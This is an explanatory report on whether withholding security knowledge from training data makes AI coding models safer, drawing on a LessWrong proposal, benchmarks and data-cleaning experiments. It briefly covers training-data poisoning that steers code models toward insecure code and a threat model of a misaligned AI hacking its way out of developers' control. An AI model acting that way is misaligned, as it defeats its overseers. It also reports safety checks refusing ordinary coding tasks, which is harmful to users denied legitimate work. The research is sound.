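# Does withholding security knowledge from training data make AI coding models safer?

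## What security knowledge is and how a coding model acquires it

A coding model is a large language model that writes software from a programmer's description of a task in ordinary language. Many of these models now run as agents, which can open the files of an existing project, change them, and run the result to see whether it works. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day.

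Code that a model writes may work and still have security flaws, and a model that understands software well enough to write it may also help someone break into it. A 2023 proposal would leave material on software flaws and attacks out of the training data. The effect would depend on what counts as security knowledge, since the term covers several things that enter training in different ways.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and two public catalogues

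A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not allow. The textbook case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose that a website looks up customers by name, and that its programmer builds the command by joining the visitor's text onto a half-finished string:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
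cursor.execute(query)
```

This works for a customer called Smith but fails for one called O'Brien, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database tries to run the rest of the name as SQL. The flaw that causes this crash is also the vulnerability, since anybody who can close the quotation can write what comes after it. An attacker can add a condition that is true of every customer, for instance, and get the entire table back. An exploit is a working method or program that turns a vulnerability into an attack; here it is one line of text in a search box.

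The repair costs nothing:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The command now has a placeholder where the name belongs, and the program sends the name separately, as data. The database never interprets it as SQL. A search for O'Brien finds his record, and the attacker's text is treated as a name that matches nobody. Programmers call this a parameterised query. Both versions pass a test that looks up Smith, so ordinary testing can miss the difference.

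People use two public lists to refer to such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues types of flaw. SQL injection is CWE-89, the entry for programs that fail to neutralise special characters when they put outside input into an SQL command. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) records specific known vulnerabilities in specific products. If two web shops ship the joined query above, both flaws are CWE-89, but each can receive its own CVE number.

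### Four kinds of material, and where each enters

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how a coding model is developed, from data collection through pretraining to post-training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and code from sources such as GitHub, where programmers publish their projects, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained further using a score for each attempt. After training, the model receives a prompt, which is the text supplied along with a task. An agent's prompt grows to include every file it opens.

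**Ordinary insecure code** enters in pretraining, because many public projects contain something like the joined query, with no comment marking it as a mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a model trained on public code reproduces its insecurity. Research on the problem began with Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They gave GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, 89 unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a vulnerability, and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. They attributed this to Copilot producing the most likely continuation based on its training data, which isn't necessarily the best code.

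Far stronger models still do something similar. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed code from real projects with known vulnerabilities and had six leading models write it again. Security experts then audited 20 failed attempts per model. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies of the six.

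Insecure code also reaches models through the prompt, which filtering the training data cannot prevent. Sun and colleagues had agents fill 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects, both with sound and with flawed versions of similar code elsewhere in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and withstood the known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was sound and in 42% when it was flawed. Across five models, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. The task was identical each time, so the difference comes from the neighbouring code rather than from what the models had learned in training.

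**Defensive material** explains how to avoid, find and repair vulnerabilities. It includes secure-coding guides, the CWE catalogue, manuals that tell programmers to use placeholders, and pairs of code in which one version has the flaw and the other has the fix. Public projects produce such pairs as a by-product, because their histories record every change. Much of this enters in pretraining along with everything else on the web. Developers can use it again in post-training: Wu and colleagues list fine-tuning on selected repairs among the existing methods for teaching a model to write secure code. A user can also put a security guideline in the prompt. There is an awkward fact about the pairs, though. The "before" half of each one is insecure code, so a filter that deletes insecure code wherever it finds it will also break up the clearest lessons in how to fix it. (Having the lesson in the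 training data does not guarantee that a model applies it, which is a separate problem.)

**Offensive material** is what an attacker needs, such as write-ups of how somebody broke into a particular product, exploit programs, and manuals for intrusion tools. Models also learn this material from web text during pretraining, and an agent with internet access can fetch more of it into the prompt. It is hard to separate from defensive material. Sun and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both judge model-written code by running known attacks against it, and a maintainer does the same to check whether a repair holds. Attackers and defenders also both need to find flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and, according to Ghanem, produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Knowledge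 that serves both harmful and legitimate purposes is usually called dual-use.

**Cyber tasks with a reward** teach a model through practice rather than documents. A developer gives the model a vulnerable program in a sealed-off environment, lets it try to break in, and rewards success. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the goal is to find a hidden string that only an intruder could read. Existing benchmarks suggest what the training material could look like. Each of the 1,507 instances in CyberGym includes an old version of a real project, the official repair, and an input that triggers the flaw. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to make a model write safer code. In both cases the model learns the skill in post-training, so it depends on the developer's decision to run the exercises,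 and filtering the pretraining text can't remove this source of it.

### How a data filter works

Data filtering removes selected items before the model learns from them. An item may be a whole document, a single function, or a few tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). A program scores each item and removes those whose scores cross a set threshold.

For prose, the scoring program is usually a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the unwanted group. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes only texts that the classifier rates at least 90% likely to be unwanted, so it misses some attack write-ups. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes more of them, but also removes secure-coding guides and news reports of break-ins, because these share most of their vocabulary with the write-ups.

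For code, the scorer can be a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known patterns of flaw without running it. CodeQL, the analyser that Pearce and colleagues used, has Python rules that cover 153 properties, and it flagged a database query in Copilot's code for a login page as open to SQL injection. But analysers miss many flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the flaw in question in 18% of samples, while people who read the same code found it in 74%. Another detector caught 79% of the flaws that human reviewers had marked. Analysers can also flag safe code. *SECODEPLT* (2024), a set of security tests for coding models, points out that a function taken out of its project is often ambiguous, because the missing check may be in another file.

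In a hypothetical example, a filter screens a million functions, 50,000 of them flawed, with a detector that catches 79% of the flawed functions but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The filter removes 39,500 flawed functions and 47,500 sound ones, so more than half of the functions it removes are sound. It leaves 10,500 flawed functions in the data.

A static analyser and a topic classifier also remove nearly opposite things. The analyser removes code that contains the joined query but keeps every article about SQL injection, except perhaps the code samples. The topic classifier removes those articles, both attack write-ups and tutorials, but keeps the joined query in ordinary code, such as an old web shop's, where nothing marks it as unsafe. Either filter could be described as withholding security knowledge. But only the topic classifier removes the explanations of why the joined query is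 unsafe, and it does so while leaving examples of the query in the training data.

Other safeguards act later. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks the exchange between user and model and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

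### Two meanings of "safer"

A coding model can be safer in the sense that it is less useful to attackers. Researchers measure this with attack benchmarks, which are sets of tasks such as capture-the-flag exercises or reproducing known vulnerabilities. A model that completes a smaller share of the tasks counts as safer.

A coding model can also be safer by being less likely to write insecure code. The measure is the share of generated programs that contain a security flaw. A flaw counts even if nobody is attacking anything at the time, as when a student asks for a customer database.

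A model can be good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but write insecure code, or the reverse. After comparing benchmarks for the two abilities, Sun and colleagues conclude that they are "orthogonal". Trying to improve one can also interfere with the other. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts at ordinary programming tasks because Anthropic's content-safety checks rejected them. So anyone who claims that a change to the training data "makes the model safer" needs to specify which of the two abilities changed.

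The share of flawed programs hides a trap of its own. An empty program has no vulnerabilities. *SEEK* (2026), a work on secure code generation, defines the "secure rate" as the share of programs that pass the security checks whether or not they do their job, and a model could score perfectly on that by writing nothing useful. Wu and colleagues therefore run two hidden sets of tests on each program, one for function and one for security, and count a success only when the program passes both. Their results for two of the six models, on 450 tasks each, show why the double count is needed:

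| Model | Works and passes security tests | Works but fails them | Does not work, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 113 | 297 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81 | 250 | 119 |

Of all the programs Claude Fable 5 wrote, 66% work but are vulnerable, compared with 56% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The lower share doesn't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is safer, because more of its programs don't work. Among the programs that do work, 72% of Claude Fable 5's are vulnerable, compared with 76% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Any experiment with filtered data could be misread in the same way. If filtering makes a model worse at programming, the model will write fewer programs that work but are vulnerable, and that drop will not mean its code is more secure.

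Wu and colleagues found that the best of six current leading models produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks, although its code worked on 91.1%. The other five produced working and secure code on 16.4% to 24.7% of tasks. The tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, and the instructions describe what the program should do without mentioning security. Eight of the 150 are SQL injection vulnerabilities. Across the six models, 82% of the attempts at those eight worked, and 19% were both working and secure.

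Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks. They drew 115 of the 150 vulnerabilities from a larger pool that they had ranked by difficulty, favouring big projects and complicated repairs, so the 25.1% should not be read as the share of all AI-written code that is secure. Models do better on smaller tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested the newest flagship models of seven developers on 119 tasks that each call for a single function. The share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 66% for Claude Fable 5 on Wu and colleagues' harder tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports even better results for Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5. It produced working and secure programs in 86.7% of its attempts at 48 tasks, although the prompt did not ask for security.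 For six of those tasks, all five attempts were insecure.

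## The case for withholding it and the case against

On 17 November 2023, ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made the proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI. The post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, is short and drew only five comments, but the exchange covers most of what people disagree about. A commenter objected that a model trained this way would write insecure code, and ShayBenMoshe gave up part of the proposal in reply.

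### What the post would remove

ShayBenMoshe wanted developers of the most capable models to leave out knowledge that enables hacking or biological attacks, and drew every example from hacking. The reply to the objection later changed one row of the list:

| Material | Examples in the post | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Specific vulnerabilities and exploits | Every CVE | Remove |
| Classes of vulnerability | Heap overflows, null dereferences | Probably keep the common ones, and how to avoid them |
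| Mitigations | Address space layout randomisation, stack cookies | Remove |
| Exploit techniques | Return-oriented programming, heap spraying | Remove |
| Tools | Metasploit, IDA, fuzzers | Not discussed |

A heap overflow happens when a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and a null dereference happens when it tries to use an address that points nowhere. Mitigations are protections that make such flaws harder to exploit. One of them, address space layout randomisation, loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Return-oriented programming gets around a different protection by stringing together fragments of the program's own code. Metasploit is a collection of ready-made exploits, IDA translates compiled programs back into a readable form, and a fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until it crashes.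 ShayBenMoshe was less sure about two further items: the source code of common targets, such as the networking code in Linux, and technical accounts of real break-ins.

The post presents all this as easy. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier, would find the material. Missing some of it would be acceptable, because the models of 2023 had to see a thing many times to learn it (their "sample efficiency" was low) and would learn little from a few leftovers. ShayBenMoshe also expected little to be lost, since most legitimate users never need this knowledge and it is self-contained enough that a model without it would be about as good at everything else. Militaries and penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, do need it, but they could train narrow models for themselves.

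ShayBenMoshe expected the filter to reduce the risks of misuse and misalignment. A criminal who wanted a model's help would have to train an advanced one, or get hold of an existing model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train it further, and both take know-how, money and time. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and in many such scenarios the system hacks its way out of their control. A model that knew nothing about hacking would first have to look it up or invent it, and ShayBenMoshe thought that models would become dangerous in other ways before they could do either. The filter would therefore allow more time for safety research. ShayBenMoshe explicitly did not promise much protection against a superintelligence.

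Both gains make a model safer in the sense that it is less useful to attackers, if the model itself counts as the attacker in the misalignment case. ShayBenMoshe did not claim that a filtered model would write better code.

### The objection and the reply

The commenter objected that "excluding cybersecurity information means that the model will write insecure code," and that some of this code will go onto the internet without review by anyone who thinks about security. The flaws can then harm other people too, because some of them let attackers add the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At best, the model would recognize the gaps in its knowledge and tell users to go elsewhere for secure code, but the commenter doubted that people in a hurry would listen. Ghanem cites a controlled study that supports this doubt, in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure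 code than those without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

The commenter also mentioned a more extreme option: training the model on no code at all. That would remove the dangerous abilities without producing a model that appears to solve the user's problem but leaves a security vulnerability. A similar wish appears in a comment in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, but its writer sees no realistic path to it, because coding ability is among the main economic reasons for building these systems.

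ShayBenMoshe agreed that a model that knew nothing about security might write less secure code, but argued that writing safe code "requires quite different knowledge from offensive cybersecurity". A programmer needs to know the common vulnerabilities, which are often just ordinary bugs, and how to avoid them. That information should probably stay in the training data, at least for code-completion models. The compiler and the operating system apply mitigations automatically, and exploit techniques have no bearing on a developer's work. Developers also don't need a list of past CVEs to write safe code, although an attacker can use one against victims who haven't yet installed the patch.

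This argument is convincing for much of the list. A programmer can write parameterised queries for a whole career without hearing of return-oriented programming. ShayBenMoshe went slightly too far on mitigations, since in a C project the programmer or agent chooses the compiler options that turn several of them on. The reply also leaves out fuzzers, which software maintainers routinely use to find flaws before attackers do.

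However, the reply changes the proposal. The post's removal list included classes of vulnerability such as heap overflows, and the reply would leave the common ones in the training data. The narrower list makes the filter harder to build. A filter for the original list could select by topic, but the new one has to keep a tutorial on avoiding heap overflows and remove one on exploiting them, even though both have to begin by explaining what a heap overflow is. If common vulnerabilities are often ordinary bugs, the filter has to deal with ordinary bug reports too.

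The exception for code-completion models now covers nearly all the leading models of 2026, because they are general models that also write code. In 2023, when ShayBenMoshe noted that code-completion models "are not necessarily all models", one could still imagine a general assistant that had little to do with programming.

Sample efficiency is also a problem for the reply. If models learn so slowly that a leaky filter is good enough, they may also need thousands of real cases to understand what a heap overflow is, and many of those cases are in the CVE records. ShayBenMoshe anticipated this point and called the effect insignificant, but did not explain why in the thread.

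### The imitation argument

In brackets, the reply adds another thought: it is not obvious that showing a model unsafe code doesn't make it write more of it. This is a separate argument for filtering, and unlike the post it promises more secure code. Written out, it goes:

1. Public code contains many vulnerabilities, and mostly nothing marks them as mistakes.
2. A model that learns to predict code reproduces the patterns it has read, including the flawed ones.
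3. A filter can remove a larger part of the flawed code than of the sound code.
4. So a model trained on filtered code will write fewer vulnerabilities.

The idea is older than the post. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, suggests that a model can pick up "bad habits" from its training data.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and it may become more true over time. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of a feedback loop in which insecure code written by today's models ends up in the training data of later ones.

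A good deal of circumstantial evidence supports the second premise. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examines a flawed pattern that recurs across GitHub, a way of serving files that lets a visitor read files on the machine outside the permitted folder. The researchers asked several popular chatbots for file-serving code, and 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. When they asked for a secure version from the start, 56 of 80 still had it.

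*Broken by Default* (2026) makes a similar case about C programs that request memory. These programs multiply the number of items by the size of each. If the product is too large for the computer's number format, it wraps round to a small number, so the program receives too little memory and writes past the end of it. A check before the multiplication prevents this, but the great majority of C code on the internet lacks one, and the models' code lacked it too. Explicit instructions to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on these tasks.

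None of this proves that the training data is the cause, because nobody in these studies changed the data to see what happened. Ghanem describes firmer evidence from experiments in which researchers imitated attackers. They added a few crafted files to the training data of a code-completion model and steered it towards insecure suggestions. This shows that flawed examples can cause flawed output, but not that removing ordinary ones would help, since attackers design their files to have as much effect as possible and an ordinary flawed file is one example among millions.

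Other results don't fit well with simple copying. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) compares Copilot's suggestions with the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same real code. The suggestions often matched one version exactly, but with no tendency toward either. The exact matches suggest copying, but the researchers had no access to Copilot's training data, so they couldn't tell whether Copilot was reproducing whichever version was more common there.

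*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, includes an experiment that put a vulnerable example in the prompt rather than in the training data. The example raised six models' rate of reproducing the flaw by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Sun and colleagues found the large drop described earlier when similar flawed code was elsewhere in a real project. The rate at which these models repeat what they read therefore varies, possibly because an agent working in a project has reason to follow its conventions, while a single example gives a model little reason to imitate it.

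### What an imperfect scanner can achieve

The third premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 functions that do the same job are vulnerable. A scanner removes 70% of the vulnerable ones (210) and mistakenly removes 10% of the 700 safe ones (70). That leaves 720 functions, of which 90, or 12.5%, are vulnerable. If the model copies the proportion in its training data, the vulnerable share of its output falls from 30% to 12.5%.

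Suppose instead that the 300 functions have a flaw the scanner cannot detect. It removes none of them but still discards 70 safe functions, so 300 of the remaining 930 are vulnerable, and the vulnerable share rises from 30% to 32%. (If false alarms hit vulnerable functions as often as safe ones, the share stays at 30%.) A typical example is a missing check on whether a customer may see another customer's order, because there is no suspicious line of code for the scanner to match.

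The general rule is easiest to see with odds. If the scanner removes a fraction *d* of the vulnerable functions and a fraction *f* of the safe ones, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

In the first case, the ratio of vulnerable to safe code falls from 3:7 to 1:7. The filter lowers the share of vulnerable code whenever *d* is larger than *f*, even if it throws away a lot of good code, so the premise holds even with a rather poor scanner. The formula doesn't account for the programming skill the model loses from the discarded code.

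The 12.5% figure assumes that the model writes the flaw as often as it appears in the training examples. Pearce and colleagues attributed Copilot's flaws to its producing the most likely continuation. If 30% of the examples were vulnerable, a model that always did so would never write the flaw, and the filter would change nothing. If 60% were vulnerable, it would write the flaw every time, and the same scanner would eliminate the flaw from the output by cutting the share to 33%. If 95% were vulnerable, which may be roughly the case for the missing overflow check, the scanner would cut the share only to 86%, and the model would still write the flaw every time. Real models fall somewhere between these two rules, and their later training shifts the proportions again. Because this arithmetic can't show how much cleaning the corpus helps, researchers have trained models on cleaned and uncleaned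 code to find out.

### The recognition argument

The commenter's objection contains an argument too, although the comment doesn't spell it out:

1. Vulnerable and sound code often both do the job, so choosing the sound version for a reason requires knowing what is wrong with the other.
2. A model gets that knowledge from text about vulnerabilities.
3. The filter removes that text.
4. So the filtered model can neither avoid vulnerabilities nor recognise them.

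The first premise is weaker than it looks when it comes to avoiding flaws. A model that has mostly read parameterised queries will write them out of habit, even if it has never seen the term SQL injection. The habit fails when the usual form doesn't fit. A placeholder in these queries can stand for a value, such as a customer's name, but not for a column name. A website that lets visitors choose which column to sort by therefore needs another solution, usually a list of permitted names. A programmer who understands what the placeholder was for will see the danger of joining the visitor's text into the command, but a model that has only the habit may well do it.

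Habit helps a model less when it reviews existing code than when it writes new code. If someone pastes in the code of an old web shop and asks whether it is safe, a model might flag the code as unusual, but it would need more security knowledge to warn that a stranger could read the whole customer table.

As for the second premise, a model can get some of the knowledge from other sources. Bug reports describe how a search for O'Brien crashes the program, and project histories show programmers replacing the joined query with one that uses a placeholder. A model could learn from these that the joined query is bad, but it would learn less about why the query matters to an attacker.

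The third premise is true of a topic classifier that removes everything about vulnerabilities, which is close to what the original post describes. It is false of the narrower proposal in the reply, if a filter can make that distinction, and mostly false of a static analyser, which leaves the articles in the training data.

A model can also know about a flaw and still write it into its code. In *Broken by Default*, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed vulnerable programs they had written themselves and detected 70 of 89 flaws. Those models are old now, but the result is enough to show that this can happen.

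### Why both arguments can be true

The imitation argument is about ordinary insecure code, and the recognition argument is about explanations of why that code is insecure. A developer could remove the flawed functions and keep the explanations without conflicting with either argument. A topic classifier would do roughly the reverse, removing the explanations and keeping the flawed functions, which looks bad under both arguments.

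They conflict only where the same document contains both materials, as when a tutorial shows the joined query and then the repair. Such texts might teach the flaw along with the lesson. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about its CyberPal 2.0 models, which were trained specifically to reason about security. On tests of secure coding, they scored close to the comparison models, even though those had received additional training in giving safe responses. This is mild evidence against the concern, and it comes only from small models. Unlike the code in a forgotten web shop, a tutorial labels the bad example as bad, and a model can learn to predict flawed code after the word "vulnerable" without producing it elsewhere.

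ShayBenMoshe's case against misuse does not depend on either argument. It concerns exploits, tools and techniques, and it could hold whether the model's own code improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### Working it out or looking it up

Every version of the proposal faces the objection that a capable model may not need the withheld material, because it can look it up or work it out from what it knows about programming.

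ShayBenMoshe considered both routes and expected them to matter only later, but agents with internet access already look things up. Filtering doesn't remove their ability to use what they find. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on biological threats can still use such information when the prompt supplies it. A developer can block internet access for a model that runs on its own servers, but not once the weights are public.

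Another commenter under the post worried that models could work out the withheld knowledge themselves, and feared that the proposal would distract from AI "smart enough to learn how to hack computers from scratch". Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, separates knowledge that is very hard to rediscover from knowledge that a model could probably recover with enough thinking time, and expects the second group to grow as models improve. Roger thinks removing knowledge in the second group can still help if someone monitors the model's written reasoning, because the model would have to rediscover it there. Roger also doubts that developers can easily build a filter thorough enough to stop a large model from guessing what is missing without harming related skills, and notes that trials on small models won't fully predict the result.

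Security knowledge seems hard to keep from a coding model. Any model that can write C has to know how memory works, and heap overflows follow from that. A model with a copy of a program can also test a guess about a flaw by running the program and seeing whether it crashes, while testing a guess about a pathogen requires a laboratory. Some facts are hard to deduce, such as which version of a product a particular company runs, but those usually aren't in the training data anyway.

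If a model can rediscover how attacks work, it can presumably rediscover how to prevent them, so the objection also weakens the recognition argument. But an attacker tells the model to look for a flaw and pays for hours of computing while it tries. A student who asks for a customer database doesn't mention security, so the request doesn't prompt the model to reason about flaws it was never taught. Filtering could then fail in both senses of "safer", because the model could still find vulnerabilities when asked and could write more of them into code when the user doesn't mention security.

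### What each side should expect to see

These positions lead to different predictions, provided that researchers count only programs that work when they measure insecure code.

1. If a developer removes flawed functions and keeps the explanations, the imitation argument predicts that the share of vulnerable programs falls for flaws the scanner can see and stays put for the rest. If the share falls equally for both, something other than imitation is at work. If it doesn't fall at all, the second premise is in trouble.

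2. If a developer removes the explanations and keeps the flawed functions, the recognition argument predicts that the model gets worse at reviewing code. It should also gain less from a request to write securely, since it has less knowledge for the request to call on. On the imitation argument alone, its unprompted code should stay about as insecure as before.

3. Extra training on defensive material should improve a model's code if missing knowledge is the problem. If models already know about the flaws they write, more explanations will do little, and training that rewards secure code should do better.

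4. ShayBenMoshe's reply implies that a developer can remove exploits, techniques and CVEs and see scores on attack benchmarks fall while secure coding and vulnerability detection hold steady. If detection falls too, the offensive and defensive knowledge were not as separate as the reply assumes.

5. The rediscovery objection predicts that the gap on attack benchmarks between filtered and unfiltered models shrinks as models get better at programming in general, and shrinks further when they have internet access. A strong model whose developer left cyber tasks out of its training, such as Claude Opus 5, offers a partial test. It is only partial because such a model may still have read about attacks in pretraining, so a high score would show that it can do without the practice, but not that it can do without the reading.

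## Experiments that remove insecure code from training data

According to the imitation argument, a model will write fewer vulnerabilities if its training data contains fewer. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, and Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, each tested this by training one copy of a model on public code and a second copy on the same code without the functions that a static analyser had flagged. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In both experiments, the copy trained on cleaned code wrote fewer flaws of the kind the analyser recognises. This is evidence for the argument, but only for small models and for flaws that static analysers detect. Nobody appears to have tested it on large models or on flaws that analysers miss.

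### How much flawed code there is to remove

The Stack v2 is a public collection of more than three billion files, compiled for training coding models. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched it for flawed code by comparing its files with an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects, rather than by using a scanner. They counted a version of a file as vulnerable if the commit message for a later change to that file mentioned a CVE number.

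They ran this search on a smaller edition of the dataset, which its makers had already filtered and stripped of duplicates. It contained 19,944 files with later versions of this kind, whose notes named 6,947 different CVEs. Many of the repairs were old. The median date of all the updates they found, security-related or not, was June 2020, about four years before the dataset came out. Programmers often copy files between projects, and a repair to the original doesn't reach the copies.

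The 19,944 files make up only about one in 4,400 files in that edition. The method misses every flaw that never received a CVE number and every fix whose note doesn't mention one. It also counts some harmless files, because one change often touches several files.

Scanners give much higher figures. In the two training experiments, one scanner reported security problems in about 1% of Python functions and another in about 6%. Part of that gap comes from different definitions. The scanner that reported 6% classifies a web request without a time limit as a security flaw, while the other lists this under "best practice". A developer who promises to remove insecure code from a corpus could therefore be promising to remove anything from one file in 4,400 to one function in sixteen. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* notes that no widely adopted standard requires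 dataset makers to screen for vulnerable code or to document how much there is.

Jahanshahi and Mockus prefer replacing flawed files with their existing repaired versions to deleting them. This keeps the amount of code constant and relies on the judgement of people who knew the project. But they did not train a model, and they acknowledge that their assumption that flawed training data leads to flawed output has not yet been directly validated.

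### A test with five prompts

Xia and Alalfi took 113,811 functions, each with a short description, from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from popular GitHub projects. This was a quarter of the collection's Python section. They ran Bandit, a static analyser for Python, on every function and removed the 6,965 that it flagged, which left 106,846. They then trained one copy of CodeT5, a small pretrained coding model, on the full set and another on the cleaned set, each for five passes over the data.

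Xia and Alalfi tested both copies on five tasks that often lead to vulnerabilities. They submitted each prompt three times, but each copy gave the same answer every time, so the comparison covers only five programs from each. They graded the programs by hand and with Bandit.

| Task | Trained on the full set | Trained on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a text | Does not work | Does not work |
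| Check whether a user exists in an SQL database | Needs small corrections, open to SQL injection | Needs small corrections, uses placeholders |
| Run a shell command | Does not work | Does not work |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
| Load data from a file | Works, secure | Works, secure |

The copies differ on one task, the joined query from the start of this report. The copy trained on everything put the username straight into the command, while the copy trained on cleaned code used a placeholder, as the imitation argument predicts. However, the second program is not a good example of secure coding, because its query repeats the condition on the username many times and the function returns "true" whenever the query runs without an error, whether or not it found the user.

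Xia and Alalfi ran no significance test, and none would have helped. If the cleaning had no effect and the copies differed on one task by chance, the cleaned copy would do better half the time. They call the result "weak but supporting evidence" for better security, which seems fair. They also conclude that cleaning did not make the code less correct, which is harder to accept because three of the five programs from each copy didn't work at all. One of the failed programs repeats the same two lines 54 times. Testing a model this weak can't show whether cleaning reduces programming skill, because the model has so little to begin with.

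### A test with half a million prompts

Improta and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, extracting 5.5 million Python functions with English descriptions from the original Stack, the predecessor of the dataset that Jahanshahi and Mockus searched. They used 4.4 million for training and kept 551,641 as test tasks. They checked the training functions with the static analyser Semgrep, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, and found syntax errors in another 37,253. They left both groups out of the cleaned training set.

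Improta and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which DeepSeek had pretrained on two trillion tokens. They trained a separate copy on each set for a single pass, had both copies write all 551,641 test functions, and ran Semgrep on the results.

| Measure | Trained on the full set | Trained on the cleaned set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one issue | 5.85% | 2.16% | −63% |
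| All issues | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |
| Security issues | about 5,030 | about 2,760 | −45% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% | −6% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% | not significant |

Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests, suggest that cleaning the training data did not reduce programming skill, at least when less than 6% of it was removed.

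Improta and colleagues lead with the drop from 5.85% to 2.16%, which is highly significant, but most of it has little to do with security. The most common problem in the training data was opening a file without stating its text encoding, and the most common problems in the output were missing parentheses and pointless "if" statements. The security figures in the table come from multiplying the totals by the share of security issues in each, which was 6.87% before cleaning and 12.29% after. They show a substantial drop of 45%, but this is smaller than the drop in issues overall, and Improta and colleagues did not test it separately for significance. They also trained only one copy of the model on each dataset, so they couldn't measure how much two training runs on the same data would differ by chance.

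The copy trained on the full set wrote about 0.9 security issues per 100 functions, and about 1% of the functions in its training set had security issues. It seems to have reproduced these issues about as often as they appeared in its training examples. But it left out parentheses and wrote pointless "if" statements far more often than human programmers do, so simple imitation does not explain all of its flaws.

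The cleaned set contained no functions that Semgrep flagged, yet the model trained on it still produced about 2,760 security issues that Semgrep detected. The model most likely learned these from its pretraining data. Before any of this extra training, it produced about 5,150 security issues on the same tasks. Training on uncleaned code left that number almost unchanged, while training on cleaned code nearly halved it. So later training on clean code can partly override what a model learned earlier. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer cleaned the pretraining data itself, which is what the imitation argument is about. The effect could be larger, because the model would never learn the insecure patterns.

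Extra training can also make insecure code more common even when it includes no insecure examples. *SoK* gave two models extra training on 2,000 online comments that contained no code. The share of their programs with problems rose by 16% in relative terms after ordinary comments and by 34% after toxic ones. This is weak evidence about security, because most of the problems came from Pylint, a general checker of code quality. After a short run on toxic comments, the share of the Llama model's programs flagged by Bandit, which looks specifically for security flaws, fell from 1.19% to 0.95%. Still, the result is a reason to compare two models with nearly identical extra training, as in the studies by Xia and Alalfi and by Improta and colleagues, rather than one model before and after training.

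### From small models to large ones

The comparison between two copies of a small model shows that insecure examples in the extra training data influenced the model's output. Studies of Copilot could not establish this. In this experiment, the researchers knew what was in the extra training data, changed it on purpose, and saw the output change.

The influence of insecure training code may be stronger or weaker in a leading model of 2026 than in a small model. It could be stronger because large models memorise more. As described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code along with its vulnerability, and it could not have memorised a flawed file that a filter had removed. This suggests that filtering should help a large model at least as much as a small one.

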